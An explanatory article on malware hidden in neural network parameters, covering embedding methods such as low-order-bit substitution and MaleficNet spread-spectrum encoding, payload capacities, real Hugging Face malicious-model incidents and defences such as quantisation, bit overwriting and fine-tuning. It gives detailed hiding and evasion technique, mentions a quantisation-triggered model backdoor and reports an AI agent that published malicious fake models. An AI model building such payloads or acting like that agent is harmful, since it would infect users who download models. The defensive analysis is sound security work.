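# Countermeasures against malware hidden in neural network models

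## How malware can be hidden in a model and what it needs to run

A trained neural network is stored as a large file of numbers. An attacker can alter some of those numbers so that they also encode a malicious program, while the network still classifies images or writes text about as well as before. Security researchers call malware hidden inside an innocent-looking carrier "stegomalware", after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that appears to contain none. The hidden program or data is called the payload.

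Images were a popular carrier for hidden malware long before models were. *Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021) reviews past attacks and finds that they made heavy use of images. One phishing campaign, for example, hid the LokiBot malware in a PNG file to get past email filters. Neural networks followed in 2020, when *StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) put real malware samples into the parameters of well-known image classifiers. Models have more room than images, and people routinely download them from strangers. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) points out that most developers cannot train a large language model from scratch, so they rely on model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish or download a model.

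Neutralisation changes a model's numbers so that any payload becomes unrecoverable, whether or not anyone has detected one. Other countermeasures limit what a model file may contain besides numbers, or let a user check who published it. Which countermeasure works against a given attack depends on where the payload is stored and how the attacker plans to extract it.

### Parameters and the files that hold them

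A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a learned number, adds up the results and one more learned number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The learned numbers are called parameters, or weights. A neuron with 2,048 inputs has 2,049 parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier used in many of these experiments, has about 138 million, which take up more than 500 megabytes.

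A saved model usually holds more than parameter values. Liu and colleagues describe it as also containing the layout of the network and the operations it performs. A serialisation format sets the rules for writing and reading all of this. The choice of format matters a great deal here because Pickle, the format behind many PyTorch files, can carry instructions that run when somebody opens the file, while Safetensors holds only numbers and descriptive text.

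In the models that the early experiments used, each parameter is a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits give the exponent, a power of two that fixes the rough size of the number. The other 23 bits, the fraction, settle its exact value within that range. With s for the sign bit, e for the exponent bits and f for the fraction bits, the last two read as whole numbers, the value is

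(−1)^s × (1 + f/2^23) × 2^(e − 127).

*EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a parameter from a real network, −0.011762472800910473, for which the sign bit s is 1, the stored exponent e is 120 and the fraction f is 4,241,251. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn the number into roughly −4 × 10^36 and could ruin the network's output. Flipping the last fraction bit changes it by less than a billionth. An attacker can overwrite the last two bytes with any data, and the value stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178, within 0.4 per cent of the original. Overwriting the last three bytes can move the value anywhere from −0.0078 to −0.0313, because the third byte from the end includes the lowest bit of the exponent.

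These last digits, the low-order bits, are mostly spare. Liu and colleagues found that they could give up 21 of the 32 bits in each parameter of AlexNet without losing accuracy, 20 in GoogLeNet, 19 in VGG-16 and 16 in ResNet-50, all image classifiers. In VGG-16 that comes to 312 megabytes of free space. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also reports spare capacity, using a cruder procedure that overwrites the low-order bits of all the weights in a layer, regardless of which weights matter. It attributes this capacity to the models storing their weights with more bits than they need.

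### From hidden payload to running program

A computer running a model multiplies and adds the weights as numbers and does not execute them as instructions, so a payload spread across a million weights is inert on its own. Every version of the attack therefore needs an extraction routine, which is separate software that collects the payload's bits, puts them in order and starts the result.

An attacker takes a model that works well, hides the payload in it and checks that its accuracy has held up. The attacker then publishes the model, often in disguise. Wood and Stringer mention spoofs of popular models and uploads presented as compressed or further-trained versions of a trusted one. A victim downloads the model and loads it, and the extraction routine then runs on the victim's machine.

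The origin of that routine is the weakest part of the attack as described, and the main papers explain it differently. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) assumes that a "receiver" program is already on the target machine and fetches the poisoned model. Liu and colleagues shipped the routine with the model, exploiting an unsafe loading step to alter a function that the network uses when it runs. Wood and Stringer suppose that a small routine runs at loading time, through pickle or code packaged beside the weights, and leave the means of triggering it outside their study. The demonstration in *EvilModel 2.0* used a program that the researchers had written themselves, rather than compromising real video software. The program took images from a webcam and passed the faces it found to a model trained to recognise the actor David Schwimmer. When the model recognised him, the program extracted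 the WannaCry ransomware from that same model in under ten seconds.

Defenders can break this chain at several points. A hub can screen uploads, and a user can check that a file is the one a known publisher released. Changing the weights between download and loading corrupts the payload that the extraction routine assembles, and a loader that accepts only numbers never runs a routine packed in the file. If all that fails, ordinary antivirus software may still recognise the payload once it has been reassembled into a program. Breaking one link stops only the attacks that depend on it. For example, a model stripped of code still has the payload in its weights, and a routine that reached the machine by some other path could read it.

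A hidden payload differs from a backdoor, the better-known threat to neural networks. An attacker typically creates a backdoor by mixing doctored examples into the training data, so that the finished network gives a wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. A hidden payload barely changes the model's outputs. It does harm by running as a program on the machine, where it can do whatever other malware can. In the prototype that Liu and colleagues built, the payloads deleted user data, fetched further code and froze the system.

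Hidden payloads and backdoors call for different defences. Even thorough testing of a model's answers will not expose a payload that leaves them unchanged. A defence that scrambles the stored numbers while preserving what the network computes will also preserve a backdoor. Some demonstrations resemble backdoors because the payload starts only after the model produces a particular output, as in the Schwimmer face case, but a separate piece of code checks for that output and starts the payload.

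### Where the payload sits

Hiding methods differ most usefully in what has to stay intact for extraction to work.

The oldest group of methods depends on exact bits at known positions. Liu and colleagues proposed four such methods. One, LSB substitution, overwrites low-order bits and suits large models with precise parameters. On MobileNet, a compact classifier that they stored at about 8 bits per parameter, a payload of 0.36 megabytes cut accuracy from 70.9 to 0.2 per cent. For such networks they devised "resilience training", which overwrites whole parameters with the payload, freezes them, and retrains the rest of the network to compensate. This worked up to an embedding rate (payload size divided by model size) of about 15 per cent.

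Wang and colleagues' other two methods look for parameters that already match the payload or come close. Value-mapping finds parameters whose bits resemble a piece of the payload and adjusts them where necessary. Sign-mapping reads a positive parameter as 0 and a negative one as 1, and selects parameters whose signs match the payload's bits. These methods change the model little or not at all, but the extraction routine needs a list of positions made for that particular payload. Without compression, each position among 138 million parameters takes 28 bits to store, while the sign at that position supplies only one bit of payload, so they dismissed sign-mapping as impractical.

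All these methods are brittle, since a program with a few wrong bits will usually not run. Spread-spectrum encoding avoids this problem by spreading each payload bit over many parameters, so that no single one matters much. *(A)iSpy* (2026) compares the two approaches by hiding the same data in the same weights, once in low-order bits and once as a faint signal across groups of 1,024 weights. The low-order version was sensitive to any disturbance, while the spread version withstood fine-tuning (further training on new data) and pruning (removing unimportant parameters). The hidden data was a stolen training recipe, but the same reasoning applies to malware. MaleficNet, an earlier method, had already combined spreading with error-correcting codes to carry malware.

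An attacker can also hide a payload in the order of a layer's neurons. Swapping two neurons, with matching changes in the next layer, does not change the function the network computes, so the order can encode the payload, as in Wood and Stringer's PermaNet.

The payload can also be stored outside the weights, in an accompanying script, in the instructions of a pickle file, or in extra bytes that the loading software ignores. Changing the weights does not remove or disable such a payload.

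### How much fits: the *EvilModel 2.0* experiment

The first *EvilModel* paper showed that a model can hold a large amount of malware. It fitted 36.9 megabytes into a 178-megabyte AlexNet, just over 20 per cent of the model's size, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. *EvilModel 2.0* ran a much larger test, using three methods to embed 19 real malware samples, from 8 kilobytes to almost 20 megabytes, in each of ten pre-trained image classifiers, from SqueezeNet at 4.74 megabytes to VGG-19 at 548. The sample did not fit in 20 of the 570 combinations. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the other 550 infected models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

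| Method | Payload bytes per 4-byte parameter | Theoretical ceiling | Highest embedding rate with accuracy loss within 3 points | Network and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSB reservation (first byte kept) | 3 | 75% | 25.73% | GoogLeNet, Artemis |
| Fast substitution (first byte set to one of two fixed values) | 3 | 75% | 15.9% | ResNet-18, VikingHorde |
| Half substitution (first two bytes kept) | 2 | 50% | 48.52% | SqueezeNet, Mamba |

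Half substitution, which overwrites two bytes of each weight it uses, changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 percentage points in any of the ten networks tested. SqueezeNet scored 58.226 per cent with 2.3 megabytes of malware inside it, against 58.178 per cent clean. The methods that overwrite three bytes did no visible harm to the largest networks but ruined the accuracy of small ones. SqueezeNet fell to 0.3 per cent when MSB reservation was used to embed WannaCry. Overwriting two bytes changes a weight by a fraction of a per cent, while overwriting three can more than double it, and embedding malware repeats that change across millions of weights.

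The number of neurons that could be overwritten also depended on the layer. In a separate test on AlexNet with fast substitution, the researchers could overwrite 2,285 of the 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer before the model lost one point of accuracy, but only 55 in the layer before it.

The 48.52 per cent figure applies to models with 32-bit parameters, not to all models. Wood and Stringer's experiments on language models such as Mistral 7B used 16-bit parameters, the precision in which those models are released. Their format, bfloat16, keeps only the first two bytes of the 32-bit format, so it lacks the two bytes that half substitution fills with malware.

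Wang and colleagues uploaded a random selection of the infected models to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and none of the 58 engines flagged any of them. The researchers had expected this because the files were not programs and contained no recognisable stretch of malware.

They went on to propose four lines of defence, and most later work has followed one or another of them:

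- **Smaller parameters.** Two bytes per parameter had been enough in every test, so the makers of machine-learning frameworks should lower the default precision. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the attack harder without ending it.
- **Modified models.** A payload hidden in exact bits must stay exactly as it was. Users with the skill to fine-tune, prune or compress a model can break it by doing so.
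- **A protected supply chain.** Hubs should verify the identity of uploaders and inspect what they upload, and publishers should issue certificates that software checks before loading a model.
- **Detection.** A defender who has a copy of the malware can compare its bytes with those of each layer. On an infected MobileNet the layer that held the payload stood out clearly.

Only the detection proposal had its own experiment, and it assumes that the defender already has the sample. Wang and colleagues also described how an attacker might get around the second proposal. Fine-tuning often changes only the layers nearest the output, so a payload in earlier layers may survive. A large model also has room for enough redundancy to repair some damage to the payload.

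### Whether hiding the payload gains the attacker anything

When the first *EvilModel* paper appeared, the cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik acknowledged in Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI's 'Neurons' and It Worked Scarily Well* that antivirus software would struggle to find such malware, "but this is only because nobody is looking in there." His main objection was that an attacker has to run custom code on the target to extract the malware. An attacker who can do that may already control the target, in which case "there's a reduced need to hide extra malware." He added that once the program is reassembled, it is ordinary malware again and ordinary tools can catch it.

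Wood and Stringer argue that a scanner that would flag a payload may miss the routine that extracts it from a model's weights, because the routine consists mainly of operations on arrays of numbers, as ordinary machine-learning code does. The routine can also be delivered separately from the model. In their view, the attacker thus splits one suspicious object into two, the model and the routine, that each look harmless.

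The reply correctly answers the claim that hiding is pointless, but the attacker still has to get code running on the victim's machine, and the payload still becomes visible when it starts. An attacker with a foothold on an internet-connected computer can usually download the payload then, and gains little from having hidden it there beforehand. Hiding the payload is more useful where downloading is impossible or closely watched. Liu and colleagues assumed an isolated, firewalled machine that the attacker cannot connect to and that receives nothing from outside except the model.

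### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attackers on record have used simpler methods. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), described a copy of an OpenAI model that had reached Hugging Face's trending list with over 200,000 downloads. A Python script beside the model fetched a program that steals passwords and other data from Windows machines. Two months earlier, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a supposed language model had been downloaded 108 times. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control. The security company Rapid7 has also found pickle-based model files that install remote access trojans.

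In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) described another variant, found by the security firm JFrog, in which an AI agent published fake models whose Python files ran before the victim's software read any weights. The same month, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models from a scan of 3,273,389 public repositories. The main campaign, Mir2k, hid its payload at the end of the model file, after the weights.

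Wood and Stringer wrote in September 2026 that real attacks typically keep their payloads in code and data separate from the weights, and no public report up to early December appears to contradict them. Payloads inside the weights have so far been shown only in the laboratory. If hardly anyone examines the weights, as Olejnik's remark suggests, a payload there could go unreported for a long time. But a plain script has been enough to reach victims, and while that remains true, attackers have little reason to use the harder method of hiding payloads in the weights.

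## Lowering the precision of parameters and overwriting their low-order bits

Malware can be hidden in the low-order bits of a model's parameters because those bits barely affect how the model performs, so the obvious countermeasure is to remove or overwrite them. Framework makers and publishers can adopt shorter parameters in advance, which leaves an attacker less room. After downloading a model, a recipient can round its parameters or overwrite their last bits, which destroys whatever those bits contained. However, shorter parameters do not stop an attacker who can fit a payload in the remaining bits, and altering a downloaded model does not protect the recipient from a payload inserted later.

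### One parameter at three precisions

The parameter −0.01176247, an example from Wang and colleagues, shows what rounding destroys. Its four bytes are BC40 B763 in hexadecimal notation, which writes each byte as two characters. Half substitution puts payload in the last two bytes, B763, and MSB reservation puts it in the last three, 40 B763.

Converting the parameter to bfloat16 drops its last two bytes, leaving seven fraction bits, and rounds the result. The last two bytes, B763, are more than halfway from 0000 to FFFF, so the first two, BC40, round up to BC41, or about −0.01177979. This changes the value by roughly 0.15 per cent and removes any payload in the last two bytes. The direction of the rounding reveals at most one of the payload's sixteen bits, and only to somebody who knows what the first two bytes were before the conversion.

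If a payload occupies the last three bytes of each parameter, the conversion preserves the first of the three, though rounding sometimes increases its value by one. Ordinary malware would not run after losing two of every three bytes, but an attacker who expected the conversion could store the payload only in the byte that survives.

Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The parameter becomes A206, about −0.01176453, an error of only 0.017 per cent. Float16 is more accurate here because it has three more fraction bits than bfloat16, but those bits can also preserve more of a payload.

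| Format | Hexadecimal | Value | Change | Bits kept of a payload in the last two bytes | Bits kept of a payload in the last three bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BC40 B763 | −0.01176247 | none | 16 of 16 | 24 of 24 |
| float16 | A206 | −0.01176453 | 0.017% | 3 of 16 | 11 of 24 |
| bfloat16 | BC41 | −0.01177979 | 0.15% | 0 of 16 | 8 of 24 |

These counts leave out the effect of rounding, which can alter the bits that survive.

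### Shorter parameters by default

Wang and colleagues proposed that frameworks lower their default precision, reasoning that a model with shorter parameters would lose accuracy quickly if anyone tampered with them. In the example, flipping the last bit of the 32-bit parameter changes it by less than one part in ten million, while flipping the last bit of its bfloat16 version changes it by about half a per cent. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same connection to make models smaller. It measures how much data each model could hide with an accuracy loss of no more than one per cent, then quantises the weights.

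Large language models have largely moved to lower-precision parameters already, because these save memory. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) treats 16 bits as full precision for such models, although some still come in 32-bit form. Most people who run models with llama.cpp, a program for using language models on ordinary computers, choose versions quantised to even fewer bits.

Half substitution no longer works on a bfloat16 model, but language models have far more parameters than the image classifiers in the early experiments. In a model with seven billion parameters, one bit per parameter adds up to 875 megabytes, more than the entire VGG-16 file.

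Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, tested whether 16-bit parameters would stop MaleficNet 2.0, an updated version of the spread-spectrum method. The method adds many small signals to the same weights, so rounding errors in a shorter format could build up and spoil the model or the payload. The team inserted twelve malware samples of 0.02 to 1.88 megabytes, one at a time, into Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters in bfloat16. The clean model scored 45.3 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the infected versions scored between 44.3 and 46.3 per cent. The largest sample was only about 0.013 per cent of the model's size.

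Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, rebuilt the attack in a smaller Llama model with float16 parameters. They measured the strength of the hidden signal relative to the surrounding weights. Extraction fails when this measure is below 1, and all nine of their samples scored between 6.9 and 7.8. Lower default precision therefore works against payloads that need spare low-order bits, but not against one that makes small changes to many weights.

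### Overwriting and rounding after download

*Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) reports the first experiments on destroying such payloads in a received model. The defender assumes that detection will sometimes fail and treats every model as if it were infected, so the effect on clean models matters as much as the effect on malware.

Random replacement goes through the weights one at a time. The program reads a weight's 32 bits as a whole number u, removes the lowest k bits and puts random ones in their place:

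u′ = u − (u mod 2^k) + r, where r is a random whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1.

The sign, the exponent and the upper fraction bits stay the same. Zeroing is the same procedure with r always 0. With k = 16, it turns the example parameter into exactly −0.01171875. Anyone can verify zeroing afterwards by checking that the bits are all 0. However, zeroing moves every weight slightly towards zero, whereas random bits cause errors in both directions, which partly cancel out.

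Quantisation rebuilds each weight on a coarser scale. In the 8-bit version that Dubin used, the program finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights, divides the range on both sides of zero into 256 equal steps, and stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps:

step = 2 × max|w| / 256, and q = round(w / step), limited to the range −128 to 127.

To recover a weight, software multiplies q by the step. The example parameter comes from a neuron whose weights lie between −0.035 and 0.035. If 0.035 is the largest magnitude, a step is about 0.000273 and the parameter lies 43.02 steps below zero, so the program stores −43. A payload in the last two bytes could have moved the parameter only between 42.86 and 43.08 steps below zero. All 65,536 possible payload values therefore round to −43, and the payload cannot be recovered. If a weight lies near the boundary between two steps,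 a payload could change which way it rounds, but that preserves at most one bit in sixteen.

A payload in the last three bytes can put the same parameter anywhere from 29 to 114 quantisation steps below zero. Eight-bit quantisation makes such a payload unusable as a program but keeps a coarse trace of it. The defence works best when the attacker has taken the most care not to disturb the model.

### Dubin's results

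Dubin used seven image classifiers with 32-bit parameters. Dubin placed two payloads, a 3.1-megabyte ransomware program and a 176-kilobyte script, in the lowest 4, the lowest 12 or all 23 fraction bits of each weight used. The countermeasures were 8-bit quantisation and random replacement of 1, 5, 10 or 23 bits per weight. Dubin did not use training data to tune the quantisation, because a hub or recipient would usually have none.

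The table gives the accuracy of the clean models, in per cent, before and after treatment. Replacing five bits gave almost the same results as replacing one.

| Model | Original | 1 bit replaced | 10 bits replaced | 23 bits replaced | 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 75.84 | 75.84 | 75.84 | 4.35 | 75.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.67 | 74.67 | 74.67 | 6.66 | 74.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 67.88 | 67.88 | 67.88 | 13.12 | 67.88 |
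| VGG-19 | 74.22 | 70.13 | 70.14 | 47.89 | 70.11 |
| VGG-16 | 69.86 | 69.86 | 69.86 | 52.68 | 69.82 |
| Inception | 70.06 | 70.08 | 70.08 | 0.25 | 70.09 |
| MobileNet | 72.03 | 72.03 | 72.03 | 0.12 | 72.02 |

Neither quantisation nor replacing up to ten bits reduced accuracy much, but replacing the whole fraction severely damaged most of the models. VGG-19 was the exception, probably because its original figure of 74.22 comes from a different version or set-up of the model. Dubin concluded instead that VGG-19 was unusually sensitive, but changing the last bit of a weight alters it by at most one part in eight million, which could hardly lower accuracy by four points.

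Infected models responded to treatment much like clean ones. ResNet-101 with ransomware in its lowest 12 bits had an accuracy of 75.85 per cent before treatment, 75.84 after ten-bit replacement and 75.85 after quantisation. When the ransomware filled all 23 bits, accuracy had already fallen to 6.06 per cent, and the treatments left it there.

Dubin reports that every method prevented payload extraction in 100 per cent of cases, but does not say how many payload bits survived. Preventing extraction is a weak test, since a few wrong bits will usually break a program. If a payload uses four bits per weight and the defender randomises one of them, only about one payload bit in eight comes out wrong, because the random bit matches the old one half the time. With 12 payload bits per weight, the figure is one in 24. An attacker who had added an error-correcting code might well still recover the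 payload.

Another limitation is which layers the method covers. Dubin hid the payloads in convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns in an image classifier, and describes the 23-bit replacement as acting on those layers. Convolutional layers contain 14.7 million of VGG-16's roughly 138 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found the most room for malware in a different kind of layer near the output, so a practical tool would have to treat every layer.

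### Payloads with built-in redundancy

*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) provided the missing bit counts. The researchers tested two text models (BERT and RoBERTa) and two image models (ViT and Swin), each with 86 to 125 million parameters in 32-bit form. The payloads were a 134-kilobyte script and a compiled program of about 9 megabytes. The researchers tested plain payloads and four kinds protected against damage. One had its bits shuffled so that errors would not cluster, one repeated every bit three times, one repeated every bit five times, and one used a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code.

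Their own defence, GrayShield, overwrites 19 of the 23 fraction bits in each treated weight. The replacement bits come from a Gray code, a sequence of binary numbers in which each differs from the next in a single bit, and a secret key sets the starting point for each block of weights. The researchers compared GrayShield with a fixed pattern written over the same bits, with 8-bit quantisation and with several kinds of random disturbance. A result of 50 per cent in the table means that an attacker does no better than guessing each bit at random.

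| Treatment | Payload bits read correctly, plain payload | Payload bits read correctly, each bit repeated five times | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.5% | 49.8% | 0.05 s |
| Fixed pattern | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.04 s |
| 8-bit quantisation | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.88 s |
| Small random noise | 62.5% | 59.7% | 0.62 s |
| Changes to selected weights | 90.0% | 91.4% | 1.48 s |
| Random bit flips | 97.3% | 99.8% | 2.59 s |

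These treatments all changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, or about one answer in a test of 512 examples, but their effects on the payload differed greatly. After random bit flips, an attacker who had repeated each bit five times could still recover 99.8 per cent of the payload. According to Foundjem and colleagues, one common type of error-correcting code tolerates about 8 per cent wrong bits, so a few scattered changes are not a dependable defence.

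A short proof shows why complete overwriting works. Let P be the payload and G the bits that the defender writes, chosen without regard to P. If the defender replaces every bit that the extraction routine reads, the routine gets G, whatever P was. The mutual information between the payload and the routine's output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is therefore exactly zero. An error-correcting code can't recover the payload, because it needs some of the encoded message to survive.

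Foundjem and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires neither the Gray code nor the key. A fixed pattern or zeroing works just as well. They prefer GrayShield because it shifts the distribution of the weights about 25 times less than the fixed pattern. But there is no meaningful difference in accuracy, so a defender loses little by choosing the simpler method.

The guarantee covers only the bits that the defender overwrites, which leaves out the top four fraction bits. Foundjem and colleagues overwrote the lowest 19, reasoning that a deeper payload would noticeably harm the model. Their measurements support that argument only weakly, because even payloads that filled all 23 fraction bits of the weights that held them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

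The attacker has an advantage because the 9-megabyte program fits into the fraction bits of about three million weights, a few per cent of the model, while a defender who does not know which weights hold it has to treat them all. Dubin's 23-bit results show that this can badly damage the model. GrayShield also skips the embedding layers, which turn words or image patches into numbers, and the final classifying layer. The tests put no payloads in those layers, but a real attacker could. A bfloat16 model has only seven fraction bits, so the 19-bit setting cannot apply to it.

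### Whether quantisation defeats MaleficNet

Hitaj and colleagues say that quantising a model after the malware has been inserted can defeat MaleficNet, and Gilkarov and Dubin write that quantisation "seems to work" against it. Hitaj and colleagues also report that MaleficNet succeeds with fewer bits per parameter. This is consistent with the other findings, because the Llama 2 model in their experiment was already in bfloat16 when they inserted the malware. The experiment shows that shorter default parameters do not keep MaleficNet out, but it does not show what happens when a recipient quantises an infected model.

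Both papers provide little evidence on how quantisation affects the hidden signal. Gilkarov and Dubin point out that the MaleficNet paper offers no proof, but their own experiments measured the effect of random noise, not of quantisation.

The noise results give some reason to doubt that rounding would destroy MaleficNet's signal. Rounding to the nearest step introduces an error that, in the standard approximation Kurt uses, is spread evenly over one step and has a standard deviation of step/√12. For the 8-bit example above, that is about 0.00008. Gilkarov and Dubin found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 had no visible effect on the signal. They needed 0.1 to drown it out, which reduced the image classifiers' accuracy to chance. Even noise of 0.001 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.8 to 48.8 per cent.

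If rounding errors behave like random noise, much of a signal that spreads each payload bit across many weights could survive 8-bit quantisation, because the small errors average out. This is an estimate, not a test result, and real models often have larger quantisation steps, and therefore larger errors. Quantisation also changes how the file stores its weights, so an extraction routine written for the original format would fail until the attacker adapted it. This hinders the attacker but protects less well than erasing the payload.

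PermaNet's neuron-order encoding is more fragile. Wood and Stringer acknowledge that it does not survive quantisation, because its extraction routine works out the order from values that rounding changes. They think this limits how far such malware could spread, because quantised models have become so common, but suggest that an attacker might design a version whose calculation gives the same result before and after rounding.

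### What quantisation costs the user

A single command can now quantise a language model in llama.cpp, although Hitaj and colleagues doubted that ordinary users would have the skill to quantise a model, and Gilkarov and Dubin call the process highly complex. Kurt used that command to produce 13 quantised versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, and compared them with the float16 original on five benchmarks. The format names in the table begin with the approximate number of bits per weight. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, so lower is better.

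| Format | Reduction in size | Average of five benchmarks | GSM8K | Perplexity | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | none | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 | 2.83 |
| Q8_0 | 46.9% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 | 5.03 |
| Q6_K | 59.0% | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 | 6.33 |
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Q4_K_S | 70.8% | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 | 4.65 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 | 6.52 |
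| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 | 9.91 |

Down to about four bits, the average score stays within half a point of the original, and Kurt warns against reading anything into the slight gain at five bits. The losses become serious only in the smallest 3-bit version, which drops more than nine points on mathematics. Unlike most security measures, rounding also makes the file smaller and speeds up text generation on an ordinary processor, though most formats processed long prompts more slowly than float16. Kurt tested only one model, however, and others may tolerate rounding less well.

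Coarser steps also destroy more of a payload. Suppose a 4-bit format divides the range up to 0.035 into eight steps on each side of zero. The example parameter then becomes −3 steps. A payload in its last three bytes can now produce only six different values, compared with 86 at 8 bits.

The protection depends on who quantises the model. Hitaj and colleagues expect most users to download a model that somebody else has already quantised, and an attacker who uploads such a model can insert the payload after quantising it. Users are better protected if they download the original publisher's 16-bit file and quantise it themselves. Even then, Kurt notes that llama.cpp keeps some parts of a model, such as the embeddings, at higher precision, and a payload there may survive with little or no damage.

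Quantising an untrusted model also carries a risk. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker can prepare a model so that converting it to fewer bits activates malicious behaviour. Destroying low-order bits does not remove such a flaw and may trigger it. A user who quantises a model from an unknown source should therefore test the converted version, because good results from the original are weak evidence of how the converted version will behave.

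## Fine-tuning and pruning a downloaded model

People often fine-tune a downloaded model to improve it at their own task, or prune it to make it run faster. Either change can break a hidden payload as a side effect, and Wang and colleagues recommended both as defences. Both work against a payload that needs every bit intact, if they change the weights that hold it. MaleficNet's payloads don't depend on any single weight, so they survive ordinary amounts of fine-tuning or pruning.

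### What happens to the stored bits

During fine-tuning, software runs the model on a batch of examples and measures how wrong its answers are. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number the user sets. The software repeats this thousands of times. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

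Suppose fine-tuning moves the example parameter from the previous section, −0.01176247, to −0.01177247. This changes the value by less than 0.1%, which will hardly affect the model. But it also changes the last two bytes from B763 to E154, so nine of the sixteen bits that half substitution fills with malware are now wrong. The same thing happens in every other weight that moves.

Damage to the hidden malware can stop it from running at all if the attacker's code checks it first. In *Attacks on machine learning models based on the PyTorch framework*, Bidzhiev and Namiot describe an extraction routine that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the reassembled program and runs the program only if the hash matches that of the original. A single wrong bit is enough to make the hashes differ, so they list changing a model's weights or layout among the countermeasures.

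Light fine-tuning does less damage to a hidden payload when the model's weights are 16-bit. Near −0.0118, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a total change of 0.00001 disappears when the software rounds the weight to save it. Many weights may therefore keep the same bits. Changes to the rest would still corrupt an unprotected payload, but an error-correcting code might let an attacker recover a protected one.

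Pruning is cruder than fine-tuning. The usual method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that they contribute little. Every bit of a zeroed weight becomes 0, which erases any data hidden there. In the language models that *(A)iSpy* tested, pruning a tenth of the weights was enough to ruin data stored in low-order bits.

### Weights that fine-tuning does not reach

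Users often freeze most of a network's layers to save time and memory. Fine-tuning does not update frozen layers, so a payload in them survives unchanged. Some users replace the last few layers, but an attacker can avoid putting any payload there, as Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*.

This weakness is greater in large language models, which are often fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes all the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so a payload in the original weights stays intact unless the user later merges the additional weights into them.

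Attackers can use freezing too, as in Liu and colleagues' resilience training. In the first *EvilModel* paper, Wang and colleagues likewise froze a layer, retrained the rest of the model, and recovered the payloads intact, because freezing keeps a layer's weights unchanged. Retraining is therefore no evidence that a model is clean.

A user who fine-tunes a model as a defence should let every layer change, including the normalisation layers and biases. Comparing each weight before and after fine-tuning will show which parts of the model kept their old bits.

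### How MaleficNet stores a bit in many weights

In *MaleficNet* (2022), Hitaj, Pagnotta and three colleagues set out to defeat this kind of cleaning. Their method, which MaleficNet 2.0 also uses, treats the weights as a noisy radio channel and the payload as a message sent over it. It borrows spread-spectrum encoding, which lets many phones share the same frequencies, from mobile telephony.

The attacker starts by adding redundancy to the payload with an error-correcting code. In MaleficNet 2.0 this doubles the payload's length. The attacker then writes each bit as +1 or −1 and gives it a secret pattern of its own, a random sequence of +1s and −1s with one entry for every weight in a block. Multiplying the pattern by the bit and by a small strength, γ, produces a faint signal, which the attacker adds to the weights. Several bits share the same block, so each weight receives a little of all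 of them:

w′ᵢ = wᵢ + γ × (b₁c₁ᵢ + b₂c₂ᵢ + … + b_d c_dᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the original weight, d is the number of bits in the block, b₁ is the first bit, and c₁ᵢ is the entry for weight i in the first bit's pattern.

The extraction routine recovers a bit by correlation. It multiplies every weight in the block by the corresponding entry of that bit's pattern and adds up the results. For the first bit, in a block of N weights, the total is

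R₁ = Nγb₁ + Σ c₁ᵢwᵢ + interference from the other bits.

The first term is the signal. Each entry of the pattern multiplied by itself is 1, so the N small contributions all have the same sign and add up. The second term is the original weights with random signs, which largely cancel out. The other bits' patterns are unrelated to the first, so they largely cancel too. The routine reads the bit as +1 if R₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The error-correcting code then corrects the misread bits.

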